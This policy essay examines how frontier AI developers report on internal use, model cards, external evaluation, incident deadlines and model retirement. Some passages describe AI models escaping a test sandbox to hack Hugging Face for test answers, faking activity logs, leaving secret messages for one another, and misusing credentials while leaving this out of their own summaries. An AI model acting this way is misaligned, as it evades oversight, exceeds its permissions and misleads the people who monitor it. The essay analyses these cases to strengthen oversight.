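One weakness is that the company itself judges how much the risk has risen, so a company that underestimates a new model's risk will also report too little about it. Numerical triggers would help here, as they would at checkpoints. The example company could commit to a full report whenever its cyber score rises by 10 points or it doubles the time its model is allowed to work unsupervised.

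A report that compares an internal model's risk with that of public models should also give the absolute results. Delaney and colleagues want companies to show that internal use adds little risk beyond that of publicly available AI, but if public models become dangerous, an internal model can add little risk and still be dangerous. Charnock and colleagues worry that a company could similarly defend its internal governance by pointing to a competitor whose governance is worse.

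### AI's part in building the next model

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had called SB 53 inadequate as a federal standard, proposed that developers disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the proposal as a way to give the federal government a closer look while a task force under Jay Clayton shapes its relationship with developers.

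ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) had proposed a detailed system for such disclosures. The system borrows from the rules for companies listed on American stock exchanges, which file quarterly accounts and report major events within days. Developers would file confidential reports on how far they had automated their research, both every quarter and within four business days of discovering a material change. The rules would cover companies that have started a training run of at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

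ARI singles out automated research because it could speed up every other risk, and because people oversee less of the work as automation grows. The filings would also provide evidence on the disputed question of whether AI that improves AI leads to runaway progress or stalls.

The main measure is the share of computing that goes to autonomous work. An auditor can check this against records, whereas a company's estimate of the researcher-hours its models have saved is guesswork, which ARI allows only as a supplement. A company could still lower the figure by having someone click "approve" every hour and calling the work supervised, so ARI includes a test of meaningful oversight. Its criteria include whether people can step in before the model's output enters the research, and whether the output arrives slowly enough for them to assess it properly.

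For the example run, ARI's deadline would be the earliest. If the first day of staff use, Thursday 1 July, counted as a material change, the filing would be due by 8 July, allowing for the Independence Day holiday. The deadline under the 14-day rule would be 15 July, and the first quarterly summary under California law might not arrive until 30 September.

All these reports can still arrive after staff have started using the model. Anthropic put Mythos Preview through a 24-hour alignment review before internal use, so a company can have some results by then. It could send those results in a one-page notice before internal use begins, and the full report within two weeks.

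### An internal-use report for the example run

The example company might file this on 14 July 2027, covering 1 to 12 July.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Checkpoint of 30 June, replaced weekly while reinforcement learning continues |
| Compared with the company's public model | Completes 31% of simulated network attacks, against 12%; capability threshold 50% |
| Share of internal inference | 40% |
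| Tasks | Writes training code, creates reinforcement learning tasks, runs evaluations |
| Autonomy | Usually 2 hours without human input; limit 12 hours |
| Human review | Ten experts read 930 of 1,500 changes to the training code; another model checked the rest |
| Behaviour seen | Tried to use passwords outside its task in 5 of 41,000 sessions, all blocked; left this out of its own summary in 2 of them |
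| Test of safeguards | Monitor caught 46 of 50 planted acts of sabotage |
| Banned uses | Approving its own changes; altering its monitoring; starting large training runs |
| Access (confidential annex) | 1,200 staff; 20 can use a version that doesn't refuse requests; 9 can copy the weights |
| Strongest counterargument | It scores slightly lower on safety research than on other research, and the test was too small to rule out a real difference |
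| Decision | Continue; next report by 14 August, or within 14 days of a cyber score above 40% |

The access figures are in an annex because Delaney and colleagues want details about insiders kept out of the rest of the report, where they could help a malicious employee. They also ask for the strongest argument against the company's conclusion.

The review entry is more useful with counts than with a percentage alone. The experts read 62% of the changes to the training code, which leaves 570 that no person looked at. Over the period's seven working days, each expert read about 13 changes a day and had at most 36 minutes for each. That might be enough for small edits but would be far too little for a new reward scheme.

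The monitor caught 92% of attempts, but there were only 50, so its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. At the low end, it would miss nearly one attempt in five.

Two omitted password attempts are too few to prove anything, but they combine the two faults that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra. A reader would learn of them 79 days before release. The company would have time to look for the cause, and the overseer could ask for the same figures in August.

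### In the model report or on its own

A company could instead put all this information in a section of its model report. Charnock and colleagues see the appeal of this, since the report already exists and the section can cover only how internal models helped to build the model on sale. The EU Code already has a similar requirement that developers describe how they have used the model, including to develop other models.

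They still prefer a separate periodic report, and the two cases from 2026 support that preference. Anthropic's system card described internal use frankly, but six weeks after that use began. A model that is shelved gets no system card. Much of what internal models do, such as running evaluations or everyday research, doesn't belong to any particular release, so it could go unreported.

A separate report that covers the whole company may leave readers unable to tell which model did what. The best arrangement is probably a separate report with an entry for each model, starting from the model's first day of use, plus a short history in the model report. For the example run, that history would include the password attempts and whether the company had fixed the cause before release.

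### Racing, trade secrets and not looking

Charnock and colleagues concede that disclosure could make companies race faster. If a company announced that half its computing now went to automated research, its rivals might feel that they had to follow. They propose publishing only broad summaries and sending the details to regulators, or to outside experts under confidentiality agreements. This deals with most of the problem. Companies also already publish claims that encourage their rivals to race. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had raised its staff's productivity fourfold on average, which is at least as provocative as a figure for computing. Confidentiality doesn't remove the risk that a government will read such figures and urge its own companies to go faster.

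Trade secrets are easier to protect than safeguards, because an overseer needs to know that a model writes training code and how much of it people review, but seldom needs the code or the details of the method. A company can usually describe how it trains a model to behave without showing anyone how to get round its defences, but a precise account of its monitoring could help an attacker or the model itself. Delaney and colleagues advise companies to consider, when they decide what to redact, that a misbehaving AI system might read the report.

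The harder objection to any of these reports is that a company might stop looking for problems. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their written claims could later embarrass them. That seems optimistic while outsiders can rarely check the claims, although METR has begun to assess several companies' internal models. ARI would not penalise a company just for making a truthful disclosure, and would protect one that corrects its own errors in good faith, but would punish knowingly false statements and missing records. This approach would remove some of the reason to hide problems, but a company could still avoid finding them. A rule would therefore also have to require some of the tests, such as planting sabotage to see whether the monitor catches it.

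## The report published at release

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model reports, which they called "model cards", in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), before the frontier models that such reports now cover. They intended each card to be a page or two long, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021), and their two worked examples were a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the nine sections they wanted: the model itself, its intended use, factors that might affect its performance, performance measures, test data, training data, results, ethical issues, and warnings and advice for users. Fairness was a central concern, so developers would break down results by group to show, for example, whether the smile detector worked less well on older faces.

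Developers kept adding tests because a frontier model can do far more than detect smiles. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 has 319 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, whose author admits skipping some of them. A card that long can hold a lot of detail, but its gaps are hard to notice.

### What goes into it

The table lists the parts of a good model report, with entries for the example run.

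| Part | What the developer should include | Example run |
|---|---|---|
| Model and training | Version, compute, kinds of data, departures from the plan | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, under the ceiling of 4.0 × 10²⁶; biological sequences 0.3% of the data, not 0.2% |
| Intended uses | Uses the developer supports, and uses it bans or advises against | Coding and office work; no unsupervised control of industrial equipment |
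| Capability tests | A result for each danger, next to its threshold | Up to 64% of simulated network attacks; threshold 50% |
| Safeguards | The same tests with safeguards on | 3% of attacks; 11% after testers spent 120 hours trying to get round the safeguards |
| Outside evaluation | Who tested what, for how long, with what access | Two groups; three weeks in June, six weeks from 1 August |
| Remaining risk | What could still go wrong, and how likely it is | New ways round the safeguards; rare attempts to use passwords outside the task |
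| Decision | Who approved the release, when, on what evidence, and who disagreed | Chief executive, 24 September; one written dissent about the safeguards |

A reader needs test results both with and without safeguards. Results without safeguards show what someone could do after stealing the model's weights or finding a jailbreak (a way of getting the model to ignore its restrictions). A developer that publishes only the results with safeguards, which show what an ordinary customer can do, makes the model look safer than it will be once somebody finds a jailbreak. Testing both versions is also worthwhile because removing the safeguards can slightly weaken a model. In two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of its o1 model, the version with safeguards scored higher.

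Developers can most easily reduce the decision section to a formality. It should connect the test results to the threshold, the threshold to the safeguards, and the safeguards to the release. It should also state how long the safety team had to consider the results. In the example, outside testing ends on 11 September and the chief executive decides 13 days later. If the gap were one day, a reader would reasonably wonder whether the outside results could have affected the decision.

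### Reporting one test result

The example company could report its main cyber result like this:

> The model completed 44% of our simulated network attacks. This is below our threshold of 50%, so we conclude that it does not have the dangerous capability.

The figure is accurate, but a reader can't tell whether the conclusion follows from it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society on *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard that sets out what is missing from reports like this. It has 28 criteria, and a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of each and a whole point for meeting the fuller one. The standard's first edition covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but most of it would work for cyber tests too.

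Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three of the most detailed model reports from spring 2025, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, but each did much worse on its own. For its best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19. All three graders helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that grading takes judgement, but they invited the companies to dispute the results.

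The developer should first state exactly which version it tested. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so "Claude 5.2 scored 44%" would be ambiguous. STREAM recommends reporting whether the tested version is identical to the released one and which safeguards were on. If the developer tested only an earlier version, it should estimate how much that version differs from the released one.

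Readers also need to know what the test involved, and a sample question shows this best, with the dangerous parts blacked out if necessary. None of the three reports printed one. Anthropic described one private test as 33 questions on biological weapons, including specific steps towards making one, but a reader couldn't tell from this whether the model had to recall facts or plan laboratory work.

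The answer format can change how two models compare on a test. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in which the model picked one correct answer from a list, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. The test's designers later used their harder format, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The improvement probably didn't show up in the easier format because scores had reached a ceiling.

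As with checkpoint results, the developer should give the number of questions, the number of runs and a confidence interval (the range in which the true score plausibly lies). Google gave labelled intervals for its virology results, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not.

The effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities, called elicitation, matters as much as the size of the test. It includes the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and any fine-tuning. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which single elicitation techniques raised a model's scores enough to rival those of much larger models. A low score may also mean the model refused to answer, so the developer should count refusals. None of the three reports gave full details of elicitation. Developers might fear that these details would help attackers or competitors. STREAM lets them leave out sensitive details if an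 independent body sees those details and confirms in the report that it has done so.

A score means little without a comparison. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is rough, since the humans took the harder format of the virology test, but it's much more informative than a chart of Gemini models. A good report of a human baseline includes how many people took the test, their qualifications, how long they had, what they could look up and how the developer motivated them.

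The developer should also state what result would have changed its decision, and whether it chose that level before the test. Otherwise, a company can see a score first and then decide that it is acceptable. None of the three reports gave concrete conditions of this kind, although Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may prefer to weigh all the evidence together. They suggest publishing an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk, which the company could revise later with an explanation.

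Finally, readers should know who ran the test, because different testers often get different results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 public results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Some of these differences come from settings that nobody recorded, and 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test.

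Here is how the example company could have reported its cyber result:

> We tested the final model of 31 July 2027 in a version that does not refuse requests. The released model is the same apart from its refusal training and filters. Each of the 100 attacks has about 20 steps and counts as completed only if the model copies a marked file from the target network. The appendix contains a typical attack, with some details removed. With standard tools and one attempt at each attack, the model completed 44 of 100 (95% interval 35% to 54%). With tools that four engineers built over three weeks, it completed 53 (43% to 62%) with one attempt and 64 (54% to 73%) with the best of five. Eight professional security testers completed 28 of 80 attacks (35%). They had eight hours for each attack, internet access, no AI help and a bonus for each success. We set our threshold of 50% on 1 February but did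 not specify the number of attempts, so we apply it to the highest score. We conclude that the model has reached the threshold, and we are releasing it with the safeguards we prepared in June. We would have concluded otherwise if the highest score had been 40 or lower, which would have put its whole interval below 50%. Our own cyber team ran these tests. We paid an outside group to repeat 40 of the attacks with the engineers' tools and one attempt each, and the model completed 22.

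The two versions describe the same tests but reach opposite conclusions. The 44% in the short version comes from the first row of the table, and even that row doesn't support the company's conclusion, because its interval extends above 50%. The model also did at least as well as the professionals. The longer version takes less than a page and uses only information the company already had.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a high grade means that an outside expert has enough information to find a test's flaws. A company could get full marks for reporting a badly designed test, so the grade doesn't show whether the test was good or the model is safe.

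### Two reports from September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, less than three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The table draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 and on two OpenAI documents about the Astra launch, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the shorter *Safety overview* (2026).

| Item | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
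| Threshold judgement | Treated as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons, but not new ones | Meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity |
| Main reason | Still has several weaknesses that had ruled out the higher level for Mythos 5.1 | Can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance |
| Safeguards at release | The expanded biological safeguards used for Fable 5 and 5.1; a wider margin against jailbreaks | Much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions |
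| Outside evaluation | External tests agreed with Anthropic's judgement of its AI research ability | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research tested alignment; the institute also tested how well people can monitor the model |
| Remaining risk | Risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" | Limitations of the alignment tests, which OpenAI expanded after release |

Both companies link their judgement of a model's capabilities to particular safeguards, which is the core of a good release decision. Anthropic also includes unflattering results in its summary. For example, when tested as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

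Anthropic's reasoning about biological weapons depends heavily on an earlier model, though. Readers have to look up Mythos 5.1 to learn what the disqualifying weaknesses were. As with internal-use reports, comparing a model only with earlier ones can hide a rise in absolute danger, which McCaslin and colleagues call a "ratcheting" effect. For misalignment, Anthropic refers readers to its *Risk Report* (2026), which came out in August, the month before Opus 5.5. That report makes a long and carefully structured argument, but STREAM's rules don't count information in another document. This seems right for a model report, since few readers will follow an argument across documents.

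OpenAI devotes about 28 pages of the Astra card to whether people can monitor the model's reasoning and less than a page to its own internal use of the model. Its next major card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) from 17 November, improved on one point that is important under STREAM. It separates the tests that informed each threshold judgement from "additional informational assessments", so readers know which results to examine first. This is especially useful for that release because OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol below that level, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports.

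Anthropic's November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has a section on METR's report about the model's capabilities, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The card describes how alignment risk has changed since the previous assessment. That suits people who read every card, but newcomers will also need the earlier documents.

### How long outside evaluators get

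Under the EU Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators often get much less time, such as about a week for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The fullest list of these periods is miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model compiled it from system cards and evaluators' reports, and miclchen only spot-checked it, so individual figures may contain errors. The list includes only disclosed periods and ends in April 2026.

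| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
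| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

Only GPT-5 comes close to the EU figure. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint four weeks before release, which is 20 business days if METR kept access until then. The listed periods have not steadily lengthened over time, and two of the shortest are from 2026.

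In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators usually don't have time to design new tests, build tools for the particular model or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. Apollo Research, for example, received a Claude Opus 4.6 checkpoint 12 days before release. It expected the experiments it needed to take much longer to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card, and every developer should do the same when an evaluator declines.

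Longer access can delay a release and takes up the developer's staff time, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the evaluators end up testing the wrong version. Starting access earlier avoids much of this. In the example run, the outside groups build and try out their tests on an unfinished model in June, then have 29 business days with the final model from 1 August, excluding Labor Day.

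Evaluators also learn less in the same amount of time if they can only send the model questions and read its answers, which Charnock and colleagues call black-box access. With grey-box access, they can also fine-tune the model and see the probabilities behind its answers, so they can estimate its abilities more accurately. White-box access adds the model's full internal workings, which can expose dangerous behaviour that questioning alone would miss but also increases the risk of leaks. A model report should give the dates of access, the version tested and the depth of access, because "external experts tested the model" could describe anything from three days of questions to a month of fine-tuning.

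### Late and missing reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model report. When critics objected, Google said the release was experimental and promised a report once the model became generally available. It published a short report in mid-April. The version that Reed and colleagues graded is dated 27 June, 94 days after the release. Google's answer was weak, because calling a model experimental doesn't make it any less dangerous once the public can use it.

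OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. The company said the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. This is a better argument, since OpenAI had more capable models at the time, but accepting it lets a company decide on its own which releases to document. When Reed and colleagues chose their three reports, some other developers had published none even for their flagship models.

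Reports have since become more punctual. OpenAI published the cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 on the day it released each model. It now documents smaller releases too. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an October update to two existing models, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra from later that month. OpenAI might have published neither under the position it took on GPT-4.1. California's law has required a report at release since January 2026, which gives companies a strong reason to be on time. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 still left a gap in early 2026, because it covered the Thinking version but not the more powerful Pro version.

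The evidence on quality is more mixed. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but nobody has published a STREAM grading of the late-2026 cards. Reuel and colleagues compared cases where a developer and an outside party had reported the same result. The outside parties supplied 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers supplied none. Those figures cover all kinds of benchmarks, so they may understate the care companies take with safety tests.

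Companies also revise their reports after release. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic corrected several figures, including some labeled with the wrong model's name. OpenAI made more substantial changes to its Astra card. According to the card's change log, six days after release OpenAI clarified which alignment tests it had built after training and added that finding no failures in them "does not establish reliability across settings". Anyone who decided to use Astra before then did so without that warning. Both companies deserve credit for logging their changes, and they should keep every dated version online so that readers can see what each company claimed at release.

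## Reports after release, up to retirement

When Anthropic and OpenAI revised their model reports in 2026, they mostly fixed mistakes and omissions in the original text. A report can also be accurate at release and misleading three months later, because the model has changed or people have learned more about it.

### How a report goes out of date

Developers keep changing a model after release through further training and new tools, often without renaming it. A model that could only write code in October may be able to run that code on a remote server in January, with the same weights.

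Using more computing power to run a model can have a similar effect. The example model's cyber score rose from 53 to 64 when it had five attempts instead of one, and a customer who can pay for fifty would probably get even better results.

Safeguards can fail suddenly. The example company reported that the model completed 3% of attacks with its safeguards on, but that figure no longer holds once someone posts a working jailbreak. Users also find abilities that testers missed, because there are far more users than testers. OpenAI allows for this in its Frontier Governance Framework by treating one round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

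The safety chapter of the EU Code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), adds causes outside the model. A serious incident involving a similar model can undermine a report, even if another company owns that model. A better testing method can also undermine a report if it suggests that the old tests missed something.

A developer must notice all this before it can report it. Signatories of the Code monitor each model until they withdraw it, for example through bug bounties, user reports and searches of public forums. They also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as no riskier than one already judged safe. A company can't retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, or normally delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

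### When a change is large enough

Under the Code, a signatory updates its model report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on that justification. A one-line error in a filter could destroy it, even though a big improvement in translation might not affect it. Signatories also list in the original report the conditions under which their justification would fail, so a good report shows in advance when an update will be needed.

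If the developer changes the model on purpose, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before customers get the new version. If they are needed for another reason, such as a new jailbreak, the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time".

A signatory also sends the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed since the last report, if the signatory will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk.

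OpenAI's version of this is looser. It promises to decide every six months whether to update, and it won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. That word gives a company that ships many small changes a lot of discretion. The exception also mentions only capabilities, so a new tool might not count.

### An update to the example run

Suppose the example company plans an update for Monday 3 January 2028. It has trained the model with another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning, about 6% of the compute used so far, and added a tool for running programs on a remote server for up to a day. The company repeats three of its cyber tests, each with 100 simulated attacks.

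| Test | Completed in October report | Completed by January version |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, best of five attempts | 64 | 71 |
| Safeguards on | 3 | 5 |
| Safeguards on, after testers spent 120 hours trying to get round them | 11 | 24 |

The rise from 64 to 71 could easily be chance, and the model was already over the company's threshold of 50. The rise from 11 to 24 is unlikely to be chance, and it matters more because the company justified the October release by the strength of its safeguards. If the company had promised in its October report to do a new assessment whenever this figure passed 15, nobody would now need to argue about whether the change is material.

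The company then tests the two changes separately. With the remote server switched off, the figure falls to 12, so the tool is the main cause. Engineers extend the filters to the programs that run on the server, testers spend another 120 hours on them, and the figure comes down to 10. The company can now release the update. If it confirms the new report that day, the AI Office should have it by 10 January, five business days later. The Code requires a version number and a changelog, which might read:

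> Version 2, 3 January 2028. We added a remote server tool and trained the model further with reinforcement learning. In testing, the update raised the share of simulated attacks that got past our safeguards from 11% to 24%, mainly because of the tool. We extended our filters to programs on the server, and the figure is now 10%. We did not repeat the biological tests, because the new training contained no biological data.

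The changelog gives a biologist the chance to object that a remote server can run biological design software too. The company may have a good answer.

Monthly updates can add up to a material change even if no single update looks material. If each one raises a model's score on a dangerous capability by 3 points, after six months the score is 18 points higher than the one in its last full report. Developers should therefore compare each new version with the version in that report.

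SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each large developer to explain in its own framework how it decides that a model is "substantially modified" and needs a new transparency report. The January reinforcement learning clearly modifies the model. The server does not change the weights, so a company could argue that it needs no new report in California, even though it is the riskier half of this update. The EU Code avoids that argument by naming new tools and extra inference compute as possible grounds for an update.

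### Incident deadlines

Some events can't wait for an updated model report. The table gives the deadlines for telling a government about them.

| Rule | Event | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | A person's death | 10 days |
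| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |
| SB 53, California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| RAISE Act, New York, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

The EU deadlines run from the day the developer learns of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The deadline for reporting a death is longer than for a cyberattack, presumably because an attack may still be spreading. In New York, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so keeping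 an investigation open doesn't extend the deadline.

California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same way. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to the weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
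- The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Suppose a customer uses the example model in February 2028 to break into a hospital supplier's network and copy its records, and the attack injures nobody. The company would have to send the EU a report within five days, an update at least every four weeks until the incident was resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. It probably wouldn't have to report the incident to California or New York.

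At first, these rules require much less than a full explanation. California requires the date, a short plain description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The EU's first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, and the root-cause analysis can follow later. Developers complain that short deadlines produce unreliable reports, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns against deadlines that assume the company has already found the root cause. That objection would be fair if the rules required a full explanation within 72 hours.

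### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters off. The models escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the breach to its testing. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said the following week that its models were responsible.

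On 10 August a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. For three of the four kinds of incident, it is easy to see why, because no injuries or damage close to $1 billion were reported.

It is harder to judge whether the episode counted as deception. METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer. The law's exception for safety evaluations, which KQED points to, covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking. California could still have decided that the episode didn't show a "materially higher catastrophic risk", because that phrase is vague enough to support either answer.

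OpenAI notified the EU authorities. A serious cyberattack is on the Code's five-day list, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act itself covers a breach during testing. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, sets out the argument that the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market and ties the duty to report to market access. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers this breach reportable but warns that future ones may not be. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. An attack by an unreleased model alone would fit the exemption better.

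Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office found the two companies' voluntary disclosures about their summer incidents insufficient and demanded more. By early December, Bloomberg was reporting that the Commission planned to formally investigate both companies.

OpenAI's other incidents show that reporting practice is still unsettled. OpenAI filed an EU report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages. The Commission wouldn't say when it received the report (*The Next Web's OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). A Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about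 how severe an incident must be to require a report.

Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no general duty in US federal law to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident only if they decide that it is material to investors, and they then have four business days to do so.

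### GovAI's repairs

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* is a GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara, published in September 2026. It notes that the public learned of that year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that the agents had breached and the developers' own announcements. Several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting, so GovAI concludes that the rules have serious gaps, both in bringing incidents to light and in making sure that anyone learns from them. The table lists the brief's seven proposals alongside facts from the Hugging Face case.

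| Proposal | Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The breach began in an internal evaluation |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | OpenAI chose to admit outsiders and limited what they could examine |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI knew its models were behind it |
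| Specify which data developers must preserve | Agents faked parts of their activity logs |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | California's attorney general announced an investigation after OpenAI went public |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | EU rules don't require developers to share lessons routinely |

The case for independent investigation is especially strong. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, could study only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report was still useful, but they couldn't determine whether managers should have acted on the warnings in May.

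Near misses are the most disputed item. Two months before the breach became public, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that it wanted to leave them to voluntary sharing. It argued that broad mandatory rules would bury serious reports under trivial ones and make companies more guarded with one another. Its members have had a voluntary sharing agreement since March 2025, and the Forum says the first year led to concrete safety improvements.

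Other industries have solved part of this problem. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine of them and found that a single reporting system rarely both teaches safety lessons and holds companies responsible, because people who fear a fine keep quiet. American aviation separates the two. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collects voluntary safety reports and can promise anonymity, while the regulator keeps its power to punish.

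AI developers could likewise report serious incidents to a regulator and near misses to a body that can't impose fines. To avoid too many trivial reports, the duty to report could begin with one concrete event, such as a model reaching a network that its developer had tried to keep it off. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that after the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Such a narrow rule might therefore meet less resistance than the Forum's paper suggests.

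### Retiring a model

Neither the EU Code nor SB 53 requires a report when a developer withdraws a model. Under the Code, monitoring ends at that point, but signatories keep their technical documentation for at least ten years after the model first went on the market. If the example company withdrew its model on 1 October 2029, it would have to keep the documents until October 2037.

Withdrawal closes off customers' access, but the weights usually still exist and the model may still be at work inside the company. A short retirement report should therefore record:

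- when access ended, for whom and why
- where the remaining copies of the weights are, and who can use them
- whether staff still use the model, and for what
- which later models the developer built from it, through further training, distillation or synthetic data
- incidents since release, and any problems still unsolved
- how the forecasts made before training compare with what happened

The list of later models may be the most useful entry, though it is easy to leave out. If researchers discover in 2030 that the example model had a hidden flaw, they will want to know at once which models could have inherited it.

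Companies have promised little about this stage. Anthropic made the strongest commitment in November 2025, when it promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would write a report on each model it retires, including an interview with the model about its development and use. Keeping the weights lets researchers investigate old incidents with better tools. The company also has to guard the weights for decades, so it should explain how it will do that in the retirement report.

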